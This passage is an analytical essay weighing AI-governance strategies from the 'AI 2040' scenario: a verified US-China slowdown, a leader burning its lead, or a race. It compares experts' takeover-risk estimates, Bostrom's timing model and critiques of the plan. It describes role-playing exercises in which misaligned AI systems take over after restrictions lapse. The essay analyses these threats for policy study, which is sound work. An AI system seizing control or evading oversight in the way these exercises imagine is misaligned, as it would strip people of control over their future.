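The percentages are judgments. The supplement also estimates that a race allows about 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A about a million. But nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so Lifland had to guess how far the extra work would reduce the risk. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, only in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

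His co-authors' estimates of the risk of takeover differ widely. For burning the lead, Kokotajlo and Larsen put it at about 70 percent, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. For a race, the estimates range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo). For Plan A, they range only from 19 to 30 percent.

The 80,000 Hours interview summary gives slightly different figures. It puts the chance that Plan A "or something like it" is adopted at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo's estimate of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent. The looser wording may explain the higher odds of adoption. The 15 percent is below the authors' range for a takeover, so it is best read as a rough figure from a conversation. Kokotajlo compares this risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but still thinks the alternatives are worse.

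Some of the authors' views come from about 100 role-playing exercises, with people playing governments, companies and AI systems. Most start a few months before AI research is automated, and they usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if misaligned. About ten exercises started with an informal agreement between the United States and China, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two exercises, the governments restricted compute without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another exercise, alignment worked, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

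These games are useful for finding ways a plan can fail, but they are weak evidence for how likely any outcome is. The person playing the AI often decides whether it is misaligned, and there were only ten games. The Plan A games also leave out the hardest step, because their premise is that both governments want a deal.

Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators wrongly approving a dangerous system, especially in the first years, when they had the least experience. His next worry is that the deal would collapse, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI.

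The group's forecasting record is mixed. By its own grading, AI progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It had also expected the leading companies to be three to nine months apart, but the gap was roughly zero to two months. The smaller gap counts against burning the lead, because the leader would have less time to slow down before a rival caught up. Nobody can check the takeover estimates against events in the same way.

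### A goal is not a forecast

All five authors who gave odds think a race is the most likely outcome, but they recommend Plan A. These views are consistent because a plan is a good goal if effort can make it more likely and the result would be much better than the alternative. If a campaign could raise one plan's chance from 5 to 10 percent, that plan may deserve more work than another whose 50 percent chance nobody can change.

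The AI Futures Project argues that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but that the group shouldn't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. If enough people instead advocate something good, it writes, "it can happen." This is a reasonable position for a campaign, which can change what is possible, but a company that has to decide next month whether to train a model can't count on everybody else joining in.

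Suppose a group of experts can work either on a verified slowdown or on persuading the leading company to burn its lead, and that without them the likely result is a race. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from a race to a verified slowdown cuts the risk of takeover by 0.47 points. Moving it from a race to burning the lead cuts the risk by 0.15 points. The value of one against the other is

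(race risk − deal risk)/(race risk − burn risk),

which is 47/15, or about 3.1. If the experts switch to the deal and raise its chance by 2 points, the switch pays unless it lowers the chance of burning the lead by more than about 6 points.

The exchange rate depends on whose estimates are used. In the next table, Greenblatt's figure for a deal comes from his 2025 article, which defined the plans a little differently. Kokotajlo's figure is the 15 percent from the interview.

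| Estimates | Risk with a deal | Risk if the leader burns its lead | Risk in a race | Points of burning the lead that one point of a deal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 15% | 70% | 90% | 3.8 |
| Lifland | 28% | 60% | 75% | 3.1 |
| Greenblatt | 7% | 20% | 45% | 1.5 |

All three would rather add a percentage point to the chance of an international deal than to the chance that the leading company burns its lead. But Greenblatt thinks burning the lead works fairly well, so he should be much less willing to reduce the chance of it in exchange for a better chance of a deal. If the company were easy to persuade and a treaty were nearly out of reach, his estimates could favour trying to persuade the company.

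The case for trying talks first depends heavily on whether the government could still burn its lead if they failed. If failed talks used up the time for that, so that failure meant a race, then on Lifland's figures talks would need at least a 32 percent chance of success (15/47) to be the better choice. If the lead would remain, any chance of success would make talks worth trying. The authors' estimate of 3 to 15 percent can't be compared directly with the 32 percent threshold, because it also accounts for the chance that Washington never tries.

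### What a delay costs

A slowdown would delay any benefits of superintelligence. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the population. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths, or 7 percent of the population. On Lifland's estimates, Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points compared with a race. If a takeover killed everyone, the delay would be expected to save more than six times as many living people as would die because of it. By this count, a ten-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than 7 points, so the conclusion would hold even if Lifland's estimate of the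 reduction were much too high.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and his results are much more favorable to building superintelligence quickly. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will eventually die.

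Let P be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, L₀ the years an average person has left without it, and L₁ the years they would have if it went well. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × L₁ > L₀, or P < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom takes L₀ to be about 40 years. If medicine kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, L₁ would be about 1,400 years, because accidents and other rare causes would still kill people eventually. The threshold for P is then 97 percent.

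That figure is for a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Waiting for a while can still be better, because safety research lowers the risk. If a share d of people die each year, and the risk is P now and would be P′ next year, then waiting a year is worthwhile roughly when

(1 − d)(1 − P′) > 1 − P.

Suppose the annual death rate, d, is 0.7 percent and the initial risk is 20 percent. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait for people now alive is about eleven years, close to the delay in Plan A. If it removes half each year, the best wait is about four years. If it removes only a hundredth, they do best if superintelligence is built at once, because more of them would die waiting than the research would save. The result is also sensitive to the death rate. If d is 2.5 percent, which is what a constant death rate and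 40 remaining years imply, they gain almost nothing by waiting even when research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

Bostrom's fuller models also include a preference for earlier benefits, improvements in quality of life, and the possibility that each extra year of life matters less than the last. He still finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best wait even shorter. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to a system that could become superintelligent, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can learn the most. This is similar to the argument for using a lead late.

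The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out by counting only people who already exist. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he included them and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So a moral assumption can account for most of the difference between rushing and waiting a very long time, even among people who agree about AI.

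The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a 50 percent chance of dying during surgery, but a company that builds superintelligence accepts that risk for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Few people would trade 40 fairly safe years for a small chance of 1,400, and many also care whether their children and their country outlive them.

A third reply is that much of the benefit may not require superintelligence. Kokotajlo describes the pause in Plan A as a "sweet spot", where AI is weak enough to control but strong enough to transform the economy. If AI systems at the level of top human experts could cure most diseases, far fewer than 600 million people would die because of the pause. Plan A's economic forecasts are the weakest part of this reply. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that growth of 50 percent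 in a single year is realistic. If he is right, stopping at that level gives up more than Plan A assumes.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. It could also push the work towards less careful developers. The danger of pausing too early was greater in 2023, when researchers had little to study. By 2026, an early pause could make a later one easier, since governments would already have inspectors and some practice using them.

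### Is Plan A judged too kindly?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, titled his critique of *AI 2040* "Selective optimism". The AI-policy commentator Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, credits Ngo with showing how scenarios like it blend description, prediction and recommendation into one story that seems more coherent than it is because it is so detailed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* connects the charge of selective optimism to the plan's use of bargaining to settle disputes between governments, arguing that there is little reason to expect the side with more bargaining power to be wiser.

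Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, concedes much of this. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that in the scenario America "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart America.

A world that adopts Plan A probably has unusually competent leaders, who would also have been better than average at burning a lead. Some of the 32-point difference in takeover risk between the two plans may therefore come from the leaders. If half of it does, ordinary leaders who adopted Plan A would face a 44 percent risk of takeover instead of 28 percent. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would then reduce the risk as much as raising the chance of burning the lead by about two points, down from three. Plan A would still be the better goal, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

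The authors reply that Lifland's figures already allow for some bad leadership, because they are medians across different ways of carrying out a plan. They also say that Plan A is a recommendation and that only its effects are predictions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they limited themselves to recommendations they could imagine a government adopting, though he admits that they could have marked the boundary between recommendation and prediction more clearly. On bargaining, the AI Futures Project replied that the authors debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system of international governance, but that transparency, the threat to destroy compute and case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement.

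Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard, arguing that a politician who proposes something else should be able to describe a future at least as good. *introduction for and reactions to plan a* says more bluntly that people who think a deal could never happen should get to work on an alternative.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the advice, says the plan's broad outlines are close to what "fairly competent governments" would do. That is a lower standard than making only good choices, but leaders would have to meet it for more than a decade, through several changes of president. Two of the failed exercises went wrong when a new administration took over. The authors' answers are good reasons to prefer Plan A to the other plans, but weaker reasons to believe that its risk is as low as 28 percent.

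### What to try first

In the scenario, the United States makes a deal with China before it seriously regulates its own companies, an order Kokotajlo now regrets. He thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted burdensome limits. He also thinks the limits would start helping at once and would offer some protection if a breakthrough came while diplomats were still talking. On 30 September he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies cut the share of compute they use for AI research from around half to about 10 percent.

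Lifland would pause first, negotiate hard for Plan A or Plan S, and resume slowly only if the talks failed, while trying to slow China down as in Plan B.

Amodei rejects the pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He would rely instead on his three steps, which start with evaluators and a slower pace at home. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that AI can turn out well. Amodei's second and third reasons depend on that claim. So does the order of his steps, because a domestic slowdown isn't enough if a safe outcome is unlikely at any speed the United States can manage alone.

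Pausing first uses up part of the leader's lead before it knows whether China will agree. Suppose that after failed talks the United States could burn only what remained of its lead, and that the risk of takeover was then 63 percent instead of 60. On Lifland's figures, pausing to negotiate would still be better than burning the lead immediately if the talks had at least a 9 percent chance of success. If the pause let China draw level, so that failed talks led to a race with a 75 percent risk of takeover, the talks would again need a 32 percent chance. The government should therefore set a date to review the pause, well before the lead runs out. Kokotajlo suggests telling China that Washington wants to agree on matching measures within four weeks.

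Lifland, Kokotajlo and Amodei disagree about a pause, but all three would start with domestic measures. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about regulation. Evaluators and limits on research compute are useful whether or not China agrees, and inspectors could later check the same limits in both countries.

### Does a fallback weaken the first choice?

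Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt, criticise people who privately want AI progress to stop but advocate something milder because they think a stop is infeasible. If enough people do this, officials will underestimate the support for stopping, and a stop will become less feasible. Experts who talk only about the leader slowing down alone may make an international deal less feasible in the same way.

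A better fallback also makes a deal less urgent. On Lifland's figures, a deal lowers the risk by 47 points if the alternative is a race, but by only 32 if the alternative is burning the lead. A president with a good fallback might therefore offer China less.

Preparation can be worthwhile even if it makes a deal less likely. Suppose a deal has a 15 percent chance without preparation, and that if there is no deal, the United States is equally likely to race or to burn its lead. If preparation would raise the chance of burning the lead in that case to 70 percent, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a deal stays above 8 percent. The threshold is this low because there will probably be no deal either way.

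Much of the preparation would help with either plan, but preparing to sabotage Chinese projects would help only with the fallback, and if China found out, its leaders would have less reason to trust the deal. *AI 2040* expects armed forces to prepare such options under any plan. It also warns that politicians could easily turn Plan B into sabotage without any slowdown, which would raise the risk of war without adding time for safety work.
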